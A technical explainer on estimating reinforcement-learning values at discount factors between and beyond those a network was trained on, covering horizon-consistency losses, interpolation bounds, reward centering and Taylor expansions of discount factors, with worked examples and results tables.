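The weights add up to 1. The equation holds because the long wait can be split into a chain of shorter jumps. A jump at β = 0.9 lasts 10 steps on average. If the chain ends after each jump with probability 0.1, it has on average 10 jumps and covers 100 steps, which is the effective horizon at γ = 0.99. Farebrother and colleagues derive the equation from a more general result about plans that switch between policies at random moments. Here every switch is to the same policy, so the behaviour never changes.

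Values obey a matching relation, which follows from the power series:

V(s, γ) = V(s, β) + (γ−β) × (sum over t of βᵗ × the expected value at γ of the state reached after t+1 steps)

In the delay-20 example with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the first part is 0.12 and the second is 0.70, for a total of 0.82. The relation holds for fixed-policy values but not, in general, for best-policy values.

The advantage is that errors accumulate less. Suppose each update of the long-horizon prediction introduces an error of at most ε. With ordinary bootstrapping at γ = 0.99, the total error can reach ε/(1−0.99), or 100ε. With jumps at β = 0.9, the network's own long-horizon prediction has a weight of only 0.891 in each update, so the total is at most about 9ε, plus whatever errors in the short-horizon predictions add.

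### The horizon-consistency loss

Farebrother and colleagues turn the equation into a training loss with one term for each source. The first term compares the prediction with the observed next state. The second compares it with the network's own β-prediction from that next state. The third uses a state sampled from the network's β-prediction, and compares the γ-prediction at the starting point with the γ-prediction at the sampled state. The target predictions come from a slowly updated copy of the network. If β equals γ, the third term disappears and the loss becomes the ordinary bootstrapped one.

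The third term trains the network on its own samples, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Farebrother and colleagues therefore apply the link between different discounts to only part of each batch. They use 25 per cent of the batch in the maze tasks. For the robot-arm tasks, the main text gives 12.5 per cent and the appendix gives 15 per cent.

According to the appendix, training draws γ uniformly between 0 and 0.996, where the maximum corresponds to an effective horizon of 250 steps, and then draws β uniformly between 0 and γ. The main accuracy tests use γ = 0.995, a horizon of 200 steps, which is just inside the upper end of the trained range.

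Only about 0.6 per cent of the sampled discounts lie above 0.99, and 0.1 per cent above 0.995. With a batch size of 256, about one batch in four contains a discount above 0.995, although 3 million updates still provide roughly 770,000 such examples. Most β values are also small. For γ = 0.995, the average jump is only about five steps long.

Sampling discounts uniformly on the γ scale also gave the worst results at long horizons in Sherstan and colleagues' Atari tests. Sampling more long-horizon discounts might therefore also reduce some of the error that the consistency loss removes, but Farebrother and colleagues don't report this comparison.

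### Results at γ = 0.995

Farebrother and colleagues ran their tests on a simulated four-legged robot in three mazes of increasing size and a simulated robot arm that moves one to four cubes. They trained models for five types of policy, with and without the consistency loss. They ran each policy from 256 random pairs of starting state and goal to collect true future states, then drew the same number of states from the model. They compared the two sets by the earth mover's distance, which is how far the points in one set have to move, on average, to match the other, so a lower distance means a closer match.

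The table covers one policy type, a goal-reaching policy trained by bootstrapping only on actions in the recorded data. Each entry is an average over three seeds. The last two columns give the share of tasks a planner solved using the model.

| Task | Distance without the loss | Distance with the loss | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 4.40 | 4.22 | 85% | 87% |
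| Large maze | 5.12 | 4.67 | 53% | 61% |
| Giant maze | 7.29 | 5.25 | 1% | 2% |
| One cube | 1.43 | 1.33 | 55% | 66% |
| Two cubes | 1.86 | 1.71 | 57% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 1.80 | 1.71 | 72% | 67% |
| Four cubes | 2.13 | 2.05 | 56% | 60% |

In the giant maze, the distance fell by 28 per cent for one policy type and by 15 to 23 per cent for the other four, compared with only 4 to 5 per cent in the medium maze. Gains on the cube tasks were mostly 2 to 8 per cent, but a hierarchical policy, which imitates recorded behaviour through intermediate goals, gained 21 to 33 per cent. All 35 combinations of task and policy type improved, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, even with three seeds each.

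Better predictions improved planning only slightly. Success rose by a relative 5 per cent on average across all policy types, and several individual results got worse. In the giant maze, the hierarchical policy's distance fell from 3.78 to 3.00, but its success rate also fell, from 81 to 79 per cent.

Farebrother and colleagues explain this by the planner's horizons of 50 to 100 steps, at which they say a model trained with the ordinary loss is already accurate enough to rank plans. The settings in their appendix fit this only partly, because for four of the five policy types the maze plans end with a segment of 200 steps, the same horizon as in the accuracy tests. Ranking plans may also need less precision than scoring well on the distance measures, since a model can be wrong about every plan and still put the best one first.

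The accuracy results matter more than the planning results to someone who wants to read values. But they concern sampled states, and a smaller distance between states need not mean an equally large drop in value error. Farebrother and colleagues also did not try the loss on a network that outputs values directly, so the expected benefit for a Γ-net rests on the mathematics.

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reuses this design, with γ as an input and drawn uniformly, but modifies the loss to use Monte Carlo samples.

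### Learning the differences between neighbouring discounts

Long horizons can also build on short ones without any discount input, as they do in the bank of heads from *Separating value functions across time-scales*. The lowest head learns the value at the smallest discount, γ₀, and each later head, numbered z, learns

W_z(s) = V(s, γ_z) − V(s, γ_{z−1})

To read the value at γ_z, the user adds up the heads from 0 to z. The differences can be learned by bootstrapping because they satisfy an equation of their own, which comes from subtracting the usual bootstrapping equations at the two discounts:

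W_z(s) = expected value of [(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) × V(next state, γ_{z−1}) + γ_z × W_z(next state)]

The value at the lower discount thus acts as the reward for the next head. In the delay-20 example with discounts 0.9 and 0.95, the difference between the two values at the start is 0.358 − 0.122 = 0.237, up to rounding. At the next state, the value at 0.9 is 0.135 and the difference is 0.242, and 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.242 also gives 0.237. The real reward appears only at the end of the corridor, but once the lower head has learned its values, the upper head receives a signal in every state.

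By default the horizon doubles from one head to the next, with γ = 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. Eight heads reach a horizon of 128 steps and eleven reach 1,024. The upper head still bootstraps on itself with the full weight γ_z, whereas the jumps in the consistency loss lower that weight.

Splitting the value helps only when the heads are treated differently. With linear estimators, if every head uses the same step size and matching settings for multi-step targets, the sum of the heads goes through exactly the same updates as one ordinary estimator. Short-horizon heads can instead use fewer real rewards before bootstrapping, which makes their targets less noisy. This adds bias, because errors in the short-horizon heads carry over into the longer ones.

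In a ring of five states with known values, the method matched or beat a single estimator at every horizon tested, from 4 to 250 steps. Tests on nine Atari games compared game scores. One version of the method scored clearly higher than the standard agent in *Hero* (29,014 against 21,038), *Q\*bert* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where rewards arrive 12 to 13 times per 100 steps. It scored much lower in *Zaxxon* (3,291 against 7,366) and *Wizard of Wor* (2,440 against 3,408), where rewards arrive about once per 100 steps. Using only two heads and raising the shortest horizon to 3 or 12 steps brought the scores in those two games back to the standard agent's level.

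With this approach, a user who needs the change in value between two trained discounts can get it from heads trained on that quantity, instead of subtracting two large, separately fitted numbers. But each value is a sum of heads, so an error in the lowest head affects the value at every higher discount. The ring experiment measured only the value at the longest horizon, so the accuracy of the intermediate sums is unknown.

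Sherstan and colleagues expected that the long-horizon estimates of a Γ-net might similarly benefit from the short-horizon estimates in the same network, but their evaluation was too coarse to detect this.

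## Reading values between trained discounts

A value estimate at an untrained discount is safest to trust when the network was trained on discounts both above and below it. A fixed policy's value is a power series in γ, so its curve has no jumps or corners, and its values at the discounts on either side limit what it can be in between. If expected rewards are never negative, these limits are exact and easy to calculate by hand. They apply to the true value, and there is little evidence on how closely networks' estimates follow them.

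### Bounds from neighbouring values

Suppose we know that the exact value in the delay-20 example is 0.122 at γ = 0.9 and 0.358 at γ = 0.95, and we want the value at γ = 0.925. The true value is 0.925²⁰, or 0.210.

The curve is convex, so the straight line between the two known points never passes below it. Halfway along, the line gives 0.240, which is 14 per cent too high. Averaging the two values weights a reward at delay t by the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.95ᵗ. That average equals 0.925ᵗ at delays 0 and 1 and exceeds it at every later delay. For the same reason, an agent that blends fixed-discount estimates does not get the value at an intermediate discount. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an agent, with a separate value estimator for each discount and a network that weights them according to the state.

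With only the values at 0.9 and 0.95, the best lower bound at 0.925 is 0.122, the value at 0.9, because the curve can't fall. The rest of the value at 0.95 could come from an enormous reward so far away that it counts for almost nothing at 0.925. Values at discounts outside this interval give a better bound, because a line through two points of a convex curve lies on or below the curve outside the interval between them. The line through the values at 0.85 and 0.9, which are 0.039 and 0.122, reaches 0.163 at 0.925. The line through the values at 0.95 and 0.99 gives only 0.071. The true value must therefore lie between 0.163 and 0.240.

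The log-log plot is convex too, so the same construction works there and usually gives tighter bounds. For neighbours γ₁ and γ₂, the upper bound is

log V(γ) ≤ (1−w) log V(γ₁) + w log V(γ₂), where w = (log γ − log γ₁) / (log γ₂ − log γ₁)

With a single reward, the log-log plot is a straight line, so the upper and lower bounds are both 0.210. With a reward of 1 at each of delays 5 and 20, the true value at a discount of 0.925 is 0.887. Straight lines on ordinary axes give bounds of 0.827 and 0.922, while those on the log-log plot give 0.858 and 0.901. The log-log upper bound is tighter whenever the slope between the two known points on that plot is at least 1, which means the average delay is at least one step.

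These bounds apply to unscaled values, so if a network returns (1−γ)V, its output must first be divided by 1−γ. The bounds also hold for optimal values, although interpolation is less accurate when there is a kink between the two neighbouring trained discounts.

### Choosing an interpolation rule

Another option is a straight line in the effective horizon τ. The horizon at γ = 0.925 is 13.3 steps, a third of the way from 10 to 20, so this line gives 0.201 in the delay-20 example, 5 per cent too low. The table compares the three rules on several reward streams, always reading at 0.925 from exact values at 0.9 and 0.95:

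| Rewards | True value | Line in γ | Line in τ | Line on log-log plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at delay 5 | 0.677 | 0.682 (+1%) | 0.652 (−4%) | 0.677 (exact) |
| 1 at delay 20 | 0.210 | 0.240 (+14%) | 0.201 (−5%) | 0.210 (exact) |
| 1 at delay 40 | 0.044 | 0.072 (+62%) | 0.053 (+19%) | 0.044 (exact) |
| 1 at delays 5 and 20 | 0.887 | 0.922 (+4%) | 0.852 (−4%) | 0.901 (+1%) |
| 1 at every step | 13.33 | 15.00 (+13%) | 13.33 (exact) | 14.21 (+7%) |
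| +1 at delay 5, −1 at delay 20 | 0.467 | 0.442 (−5%) | 0.451 (−3%) | 0.441 (−6%) |

Linear interpolation in the horizon τ is exact for steady rewards, but it can be too high or too low for others. As a function of τ, the value of a single reward at delay t is convex up to τ = (t+1)/2 and concave after that. Interpolating between horizons of 10 and 20 steps therefore underestimates the value of rewards at delays from 1 to 19 and overestimates it at delays of 39 or more.

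The log-log line is most accurate when the rewards that matter arrive at similar delays. Its relative error is roughly one eighth of the squared gap in log γ between the trained discounts, multiplied by the variance of the delay, with each delay weighted by its reward's contribution to the value. The gap here is 0.054. The two rewards at delays 5 and 20 have a delay variance of about 41, so the predicted error is 1.5 per cent. For the steady stream, the variance is about 164 and the predicted error is 6 per cent.

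The last row contains a penalty. The curve there bends the other way, so all three lines come out too low and none of them is an upper bound. If separate estimates for rewards and penalties are available, a user can bracket each one and subtract. Otherwise, there is a cruder limit. If the expected reward at every delay lies between −R and R, the line in γ is never off by more than

R × (√τ₂ − √τ₁)²

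where τ₁ and τ₂ are the horizons of the two neighbours. This follows from adding up the line's error for each delay, and a steady reward of R reaches the limit exactly. For horizons of 10 and 20 steps and R = 1, the limit is 1.72, compared with a largest possible value of 20 at the longer horizon. A state with rare rewards has a much smaller value, so the limit says little about it.

### Errors in the neighbouring values

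In practice, the neighbouring values come from a network and contain errors. An interpolated value is a weighted average of its neighbours, so if each is off by at most e, their errors shift the result by at most e. Extending a line amplifies errors. For example, the lower bound of 0.163 is 1.5 times the value at 0.9 minus half the value at 0.85, so it can be off by as much as 2e. Estimates of delay are even more sensitive to these errors because they depend on slopes.

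If the true expected rewards are non-negative and a network's value at a discount of 0.925 falls outside the bracket computed from its values at neighbouring discounts, at least one of these values is wrong. A value inside the bracket can still be wrong, because the network's values for that state may be too high at every discount or too low at every discount.

### What a conditioned network does in a gap

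Training at 0.9 and 0.95 does not directly tell a discount-conditioned network what to return at 0.925. The Atari networks of Sherstan and colleagues show how much freedom that leaves. They use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, so the network's output is a piecewise linear function of its inputs. In the recommended design, those inputs include γ and τ. For a given state, and as long as no unit switches on or off inside the gap, the output has the form

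aγ + bτ + c

Suppose such a network is exactly right in the delay-20 example at 0.9 and 0.95. The two known values leave one number free, and the output at 0.925 is a blend of the line in γ and the line in τ:

(1−w) × 0.240 + w × 0.201

The right answer needs w ≈ 0.75, but w depends on the network's weights, and training at the two neighbouring discounts does not determine it. It can even lie outside the range from 0 to 1, which would put the output above or below both lines. Units that switch on or off inside the gap leave the output even less constrained. In practice, the same weights must also fit many other states and discounts, which probably keeps the output close to a sensible curve but does not guarantee it.

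### The Γ-net against interpolation between separate networks

Interpolating between Sherstan and colleagues' separate fixed-horizon networks gave more accurate values at the horizons in between than querying the Γ-net. On *Centipede*, the separate networks had horizons of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps, and the test horizons were 1.5, 3.5, 7.5, 15, 30, 50, 70 and 90 steps. Linear interpolation in γ and in τ performed similarly.

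Interpolating between separate networks beat the Γ-net, even though a neural network could in principle learn the bend in the curve that a straight line misses. Sherstan and colleagues suspect that the separate networks were more accurate at their own horizons, and that this outweighed any interpolation error. The set-up supports this explanation, because interpolation drew on nine networks of about the Γ-net's size and so had roughly nine times as many weights. The horizons were also fairly close together, which limited the interpolation error. Between 80 and 100 steps, the worst-case error of a line in γ is about 1 per cent of the largest possible value.

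The experiment gives little evidence about reading a network at discounts it never saw, because the Γ-net was trained at or near the discounts tested. Each update drew three horizons from the τ scale, all whole numbers from 1 to 99. With one update every 16 frames, 20 million frames give about 1.25 million updates, and about 38,000 of them would have included a horizon of exactly 90 steps. The shortest horizons in the comparison, such as 1.5 steps, fall between whole numbers, but the draws from the γ scale covered that region densely. Only the interpolated estimates were for discounts outside training, and they performed better in the comparison.

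The result therefore supports interpolating between accurate fixed-discount estimates when the discounts are moderately spaced. It may not apply to heads that share most of their layers, such as those of Fedus and colleagues, because the shared layers must fit several horizons at once.

### Tests with held-out horizons

A direct test would leave a band of discounts out of training and then measure the network's error within that band. No published study appears to have done this with a value network, although a small test in an appendix would be easy to miss. The closest evidence comes from time-series forecasting, where the horizon is the number of steps ahead that a model predicts.

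Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, trained a network that takes the horizon as an input on whole-number horizons up to 12 and tested it at the half-steps in between. The data came from five kinds of simulated random process, with 40 independent training samples for each. The comparison model had a separate output layer for each whole-number horizon, and they interpolated linearly between its outputs. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which includes random variation that no forecast could remove:

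| Process | Conditioned, trained horizons | Separate outputs, trained horizons | Conditioned, half-steps | Separate outputs, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting | 0.873 | 0.915 | 0.872 | 0.908 |
| Aperiodic | 0.733 | 0.754 | 0.730 | 0.746 |
| Periodic | 0.568 | 0.581 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| Slow quasi-periodic | 0.623 | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| Fast quasi-periodic | 0.689 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.705 |

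The conditioned network did better at the half-steps for all five processes, but it also did better at the trained horizons, where its lead was slightly larger in every case. Its advantage seems to come from a better overall fit, and there is no sign that it interpolates better than a straight line.

The network multiplies numbers computed from the history by a set of functions of the horizon, called basis functions, and adds up the results. In their main experiments, Wolff and colleagues store the basis functions as a table with one learned row per whole-number horizon and interpolate linearly between neighbouring rows, so the forecast at 6.5 steps is exactly the average of the forecasts at 6 and 7. If the half-step test also used the table, as the description of the decoder suggests, it compared two linear interpolations, and the one with the more accurate end points did better.

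In the comparison of basis functions on the periodic process, a network with two basis functions had an error of 0.665 at the trained horizons and 0.704 at the half-steps between them. With 16 basis functions, the errors were 0.641 and 0.635. The smaller network was only slightly worse at the trained horizons, so testing only there would have missed much of its weakness.

This is limited evidence about discounts, because the gaps were half a step wide and a forecast can swing up and down as the horizon grows. Value curves usually vary less erratically. With non-negative rewards they cannot oscillate, and in an episode of finite length the curve can cross zero at most as many times as the expected reward changes sign from one delay to the next.

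Tests of other recent models that take a horizon as an input do not settle how accurate such models are between trained horizons. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained networks to predict the state of a physical system T steps ahead, with T drawn from 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The network accepts any T, so a query at 24 steps would be a held-out test, but the main results are all at trained horizons. Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, built a model that samples the state a policy reaches after n steps, and trained it on a distribution of n that covers every whole number up to a cap. Their headline result is a 14 per cent higher average success rate than the strongest alternative on 100 control tasks, which does not measure accuracy at any one horizon. The model of Farebrother and colleagues had no gap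 in its training discounts either. They note that generalising across many horizons is hard because longer horizons bring more variance, which makes each horizon less accurate and can destabilise training.

The missing test would be cheap to run on a Γ-net. Each discount's bootstrapped target uses the network's own value at the same discount, so an experimenter could skip every draw between 0.9 and 0.95 without taking away the targets for the others. Three comparisons at 0.925 would be informative:

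- An identical network trained without the gap shows how much accuracy the gap costs.
- A straight line between the network's own readings at 0.9 and 0.95 shows whether the network improves on simple interpolation.
- A separate network trained only at 0.925 shows what accuracy is achievable.

Holding out a band of horizons takes more care with other designs. With the consistency loss of Farebrother and colleagues, the band would also have to be excluded when sampling the shorter discount. In the model of Chung and colleagues, the target for n+1 steps is the model's own prediction for n steps. If horizons 20 to 30 were left out, horizon 31 would be trained on an untrained prediction, and the errors could spread to every longer horizon.

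### Spacing the trained discounts

Training a discount-conditioned network on γ drawn from a continuous range avoids gaps between trained discounts. If the training code uses a fixed list of discounts instead, a reader should treat the network's output at any discount between them as untrained and compare it with interpolation between its outputs at the listed discounts.

For fixed-discount heads, the spacing determines the interpolation error. When each horizon is r times the one before, the worst-case error of a line in γ is (1 − 1/√r)² of the largest possible value at the longer horizon. This share depends only on the ratio, so evenly spaced ratios treat short and long horizons alike:

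| Ratio between neighbouring horizons | Worst-case error, as a share of the largest possible value | Discounts needed to cover horizons of 1 to 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 3.4% | 13 |
| 1.25 | 1.1% | 22 |

Spacing the trained discounts evenly in γ is much worse. With eight discounts from 0 to 0.99, the last two have horizons of 6.6 and 100 steps, and the worst-case error between them is 55 per cent.

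Halving a gap cuts the error to about a quarter. Wolff and colleagues give the standard rule that the error of linear interpolation is at most one eighth of the squared gap times the curve's greatest curvature. In the delay-20 example, adding a head at 0.925 lowers the mid-gap error from 14 per cent to about 3.5 per cent in each new gap.

Doubling the horizon from one trained discount to the next is a reasonable default, and matches the heads in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. Lakshmanan and Chopra also chose doubling, partly because a few values then cover a wide range without separate loss weights for each horizon. Doubling also ensures that half of every trained horizon except the shortest is itself a trained horizon, which their reliability check needs. A user who cares about rewards at a particular delay should add discounts with horizons near that delay. In the table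 of reward streams, a reward at delay 40 produced the largest errors because both neighbouring horizons were much shorter than 40.

### Heads or a conditioned network

Heads are the better choice when the user knows the range of discounts in advance and needs accurate values at a moderate number of them. The user can check each head against returns at its own discount and choose the interpolation rule explicitly. For non-negative rewards, the interpolated value also comes with bounds. The *Centipede* comparison also favours this option when the budget allows a full network per discount.

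The case for a conditioned network is stronger when the number of weights is limited and many horizons matter. In Wolff and colleagues' forecasts of real data, with equal numbers of weights, the conditioned network had a lower error than a network with a fixed list of outputs in 40 of 64 comparisons, by 2.6 per cent on average. Its error was lower by more than two standard errors in 12 comparisons and higher by more than two in 8. On hourly data, with 48 horizons to predict, its error was 38 per cent lower with one of the four network types and 49 per cent lower with another. With six horizons or fewer, the two designs had about the same error. Forecasting networks learn from observed outcomes and don't bootstrap, so this pattern may not hold for value networks.

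The two can also be combined by training a few separate networks at widely spaced discounts and using the conditioned network to estimate values between them. Where the two disagree at one of those discounts, the conditioned network's estimates in the neighbouring gaps are less trustworthy, and interpolating between the separate networks' values is safer.

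## Reading values beyond the trained range

When a network estimates a value between two trained discounts, the trained values on both sides constrain the estimate. Above the highest trained discount, only the values below it do, and the value can depend on rewards that had almost no effect on training. For a network trained up to γ = 0.99, an estimate at 0.999 therefore depends on assumptions about the distant future that the trained values cannot confirm.

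### Distant rewards barely affect the trained values

Take two environments that differ only in an extra reward of 1 at delay 300. Their values at the starting state differ by γ³⁰⁰:

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.74 |

A network trained only on discount factors up to 0.95 would have to be accurate to within two ten-millionths to distinguish the two starting states. If it returns the same value for both at 0.999, it is wrong by at least 0.37 for one of them.

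The exact value curve over any interval of discounts, however short, determines every coefficient of the power series, and therefore the value at every discount. But a network's values contain errors, and even errors far smaller than usual make the distant coefficients impossible to recover.

Training on discount factors up to 0.99 only moves the problem to longer delays. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step forever, and another earns 1 at every step for 1,000 steps and then nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99 their values are 100 and about 99.996, but at 0.999 they are 1,000 and about 632.

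Knowing the limits on rewards helps only a little. Suppose every expected reward lies between 0 and 1 and the value at a discount factor of 0.99 is 50. The value at a higher discount factor is lowest if the policy collects 1 at each of the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards. It is highest if the policy collects nothing for 69 steps and then 1 at every step.

| γ | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
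|---|---|---|
| 0.991 | 52 | 60 |
| 0.995 | 58 | 142 |
| 0.999 | 67 | 933 |

For rewards between 0 and R, write x for the scaled value (1−γ)V(γ)/R at the trained discount γ, and a for log γ′ / log γ, where γ′ is the discount of interest. The bounds at γ′ are then

R(1 − (1−x)ᵃ)/(1−γ′) and Rxᵃ/(1−γ′)

Values at lower trained discount factors narrow this range. At γ = 0.9, the two extreme policies have values of 9.99 and 0.007, so the network's value there would distinguish them, but it would not show what happens after step 1,000.

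A limit on episode length is more useful. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight of a reward at delay t by (0.999/0.99)ᵗ. If every episode ends within 100 steps, this factor stays below 2.5, so with non-negative rewards the value at 0.999 is between 1 and 2.5 times the value at 0.99. If episodes can last 1,000 steps, the factor can reach about 8,400.

### Values that grow with the horizon

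Even where the future holds no surprises, a network has to follow values that grow very quickly as γ nears 1. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use a decomposition that goes back to David Blackwell's work in 1962. For a policy in a continuing task, which never ends, and under standard conditions,

V(s, γ) = r/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s, γ)

Here r is the policy's average reward per step, and h(s) is the state's differential value, the total by which future rewards from s exceed or fall short of that average. The error term e(s, γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so near γ = 1 the value is roughly linear in the horizon τ, with slope r.

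In their example, the policy cycles through three states, A, B and C. It earns 3 on each step from A to B and 0 on the other steps, so the average reward is 1 per step. The value of A is 11.07 at γ = 0.9, 101.01 at γ = 0.99 and 1,001 at γ = 0.999.

A network whose only discount input is γ cannot reproduce this growth. Its output is continuous in γ, so it stays finite at γ = 1, while the true value goes to infinity. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the input by only 0.009.

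The design that Sherstan and colleagues recommend also gives the network τ divided by 100 as an input. This input never exceeds 1 in training but is 10 at γ = 0.999, so the output there depends on how the network behaves far outside its training data.

### How ReLU networks extrapolate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a trained two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. The proof assumes an extremely wide network that learns fixed targets by gradient descent in very small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of several depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly linear just outside the training data. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but often succeeded with linear ones.

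A value network differs from this setting because its targets depend on its own estimates, and because only the discount inputs change while the state stays the same. However, any ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so if τ is an input, the output eventually becomes a straight line in τ.

The table shows the values that such straight lines give at γ = 0.999 when they pass through the exact values at γ = 0.98 and 0.99. The middle line uses the logarithm of the horizon, another possible input.

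| Rewards | True value at 0.999 | Line in γ | Line in log τ | Line in τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at every third step, starting now | 1,001 | 146 | 267 | 1,001 |
| 1 at every step for 1,000 steps, then nothing | 632 | 145 | 266 | 1,000 |
| 1 at delay 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.32 | 3.52 |
| 1 at delay 300 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Extrapolating linearly in τ gives almost exact values for steady rewards, as the decomposition predicts, but more than three times the true value for a single reward at delay 20. No choice of input works for all four reward streams.

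Even when the true curve is a straight line in τ, a network may get the slope wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that networks learn linear functions correctly everywhere if the training data cover all directions from the origin, and found large errors when some inputs were always positive, as the horizon is. A slope error of 0.05 reward per step shifts the predicted value at a discount factor of 0.999 by 45, because the horizon grows by 900 steps between 0.99 and 0.999.

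Sherstan and colleagues tested Γ-nets only at horizons from 1 to 100 steps, the trained range, so their experiments don't show how accurate the networks are above γ = 0.99.

### Removing the average reward before learning

Naik and colleagues remove the growth by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which they call reward centering. The network then learns the centred value, V(s, γ) − r/(1−γ). For state A in the three-state example:

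| γ | Ordinary value | Centred value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 1.01 |

As γ approaches 1, the centred value settles at the differential value, which is 1. The average reward r is a single number that doesn't depend on the state. To read a higher discount γ′, one adds the new constant to the old centred value:

V(s, γ′) ≈ r/(1−γ′) + centred value at γ

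Starting from γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1,001.07 at γ′ = 0.999, where the exact value is 1,001.00. Naik and colleagues suggest it for agents that change their discount while learning, but don't test its accuracy.

They did test how centering affects learning. In one task, an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. They recorded the typical size of the highest action value in states from the last tenth of training:

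| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the values at discounts of 0.9 and 0.99 are both about 2.7 times the horizon. The same ratio at 0.999 would give about 2,700, nearly twice the learned value. Either the values were still rising when training stopped, or the agent had learned a worse policy. Values at 0.999 can therefore be far off even when the network was trained at that discount.

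The formula is sensitive to errors in the average reward. If the estimate is off by k, the centred values learned at γ shift to compensate, so the total at γ is still right. At γ′ the shift no longer cancels the error, so the value is off by k × (τ′−τ), where τ and τ′ are the two horizons. Moving from γ = 0.99 to γ′ = 0.999, an error of 0.01 per step in the average reward becomes an error of 9 in the value.

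Larger errors are easy to make when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In a test with seven states, the evaluated policy averaged a reward of 0.25 per step, but a running average of the observed rewards settled near 0.5 because the policy that produced the data visited the better states more often. By the formula, that error would make the value estimate at a discount factor of 0.999 about 225 too high, when the true values are around 250. Naik and colleagues instead update the average-reward estimate from the TD error, which brought it much closer to 0.25.

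The formula is also less accurate when rewards come in slow cycles. Suppose a policy earns 1 once every 1,000 steps and has just collected it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value is 0.00004 and the centred value is −0.10. The formula then gives 0.90 at 0.999, where the true value is 0.58. This estimate is still much better than one from extending the nearly flat value curve, because the average reward is computed from thousands of steps of experience and so includes the distant reward.

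Reward centering doesn't apply directly to tasks that end, such as the episodic Atari games in the Γ-net tests, because their long-term average reward is undefined and subtracting a constant from every reward can change which policy is best. For *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) built versions of Atari games and simulated robot tasks in which a reset is an ordinary transition with a penalty. Centering based on the TD error improved all the algorithms they tested. Performance with centering still declined at large discounts, though much less sharply than without it. In Naik and colleagues' smaller tasks, it had not declined. Both papers measure how much reward the agents collect, which is only indirect evidence about their values.

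### Building the higher value from later states

The information missing from one state's value curve is often present in the values of later states. In the delay-300 example, the value at a discount factor of 0.99 is 0.05 at the start but 0.37 after 200 steps. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine such values.

The derivation starts from the relation that also underlies the horizon-consistency loss. For γ < γ′ and a fixed policy, write V and V′ for the values at the two discounts. Then

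V′ = V + DV′

where D is the operation that takes a function f of the state and returns

Df(s) = (γ′−γ) × (sum over t of γᵗ × the expected f of the state reached after t+1 steps)

The unknown V′ appears on both sides. Replacing the V′ on the right with V + DV′, again and again, gives

V′ = V + DV + D²V + … + DᴷV + (remainder Dᴷ⁺¹V′)

Every term except the remainder uses only values at the trained discount. The weights in D add up to

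q = (γ′−γ)/(1−γ) = 1 − τ/τ′

so each application of D shrinks the largest possible value by at least this factor. The ratio q is below 1 whenever γ′ is below 1, so the series converges. With rewards between 0 and R, the remainder is at most qᴷ⁺¹R/(1−γ′).

| From 0.99 to | Ratio q | Terms after V that guarantee an error below 1% of the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 43 |
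| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 458 |

These are worst cases, and early rewards need fewer terms. The next table shows the partial sums for a move from 0.99 to 0.999:

| Terms after V | 1 at delay 20 | 1 at delay 300 | 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.049 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.183 | 190 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.529 | 344 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.699 | 469 |
| 20 | 0.980 | 0.741 | 891 |
| True value | 0.980 | 0.741 | 1,000 |

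### Why the expansion needs transitions

The operation D averages over the states that the policy reaches later, so computing it requires a model of the environment or recorded transitions from the policy. The value curve of a single state is enough only in theory, when the curve is known exactly. Each term DᵏV could then be computed by taking the curve's k-th derivative with respect to γ, multiplying by (γ′−γ)ᵏ and dividing by k!.

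Differentiating a network's curve adds no information. Suppose a ReLU network's output near γ = 0.99 has the form aγ + bτ + c. The series expansion around γ = 0.99 then sums to the same formula evaluated at γ′, which is the straight-line extrapolation the expansion was meant to replace.

When transitions are available, Tang and colleagues estimate the terms by sampling. They follow the policy from the state of interest for a random number of steps, averaging 1/(1−γ), and record the value at the state they reach. They repeat this from each state they reach, up to the chosen number of terms. The estimate is the value at the start, plus q times the first recorded value, plus q² times the second, and so on.

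At γ = 0.99, each jump averages 100 steps, so 43 terms take about 4,300 steps. Someone who can run the policy for that long could add up the rewards directly, since a reward 4,600 steps away has a weight of only 1 per cent at γ = 0.999. The expansion saves effort mainly when a few terms are enough.

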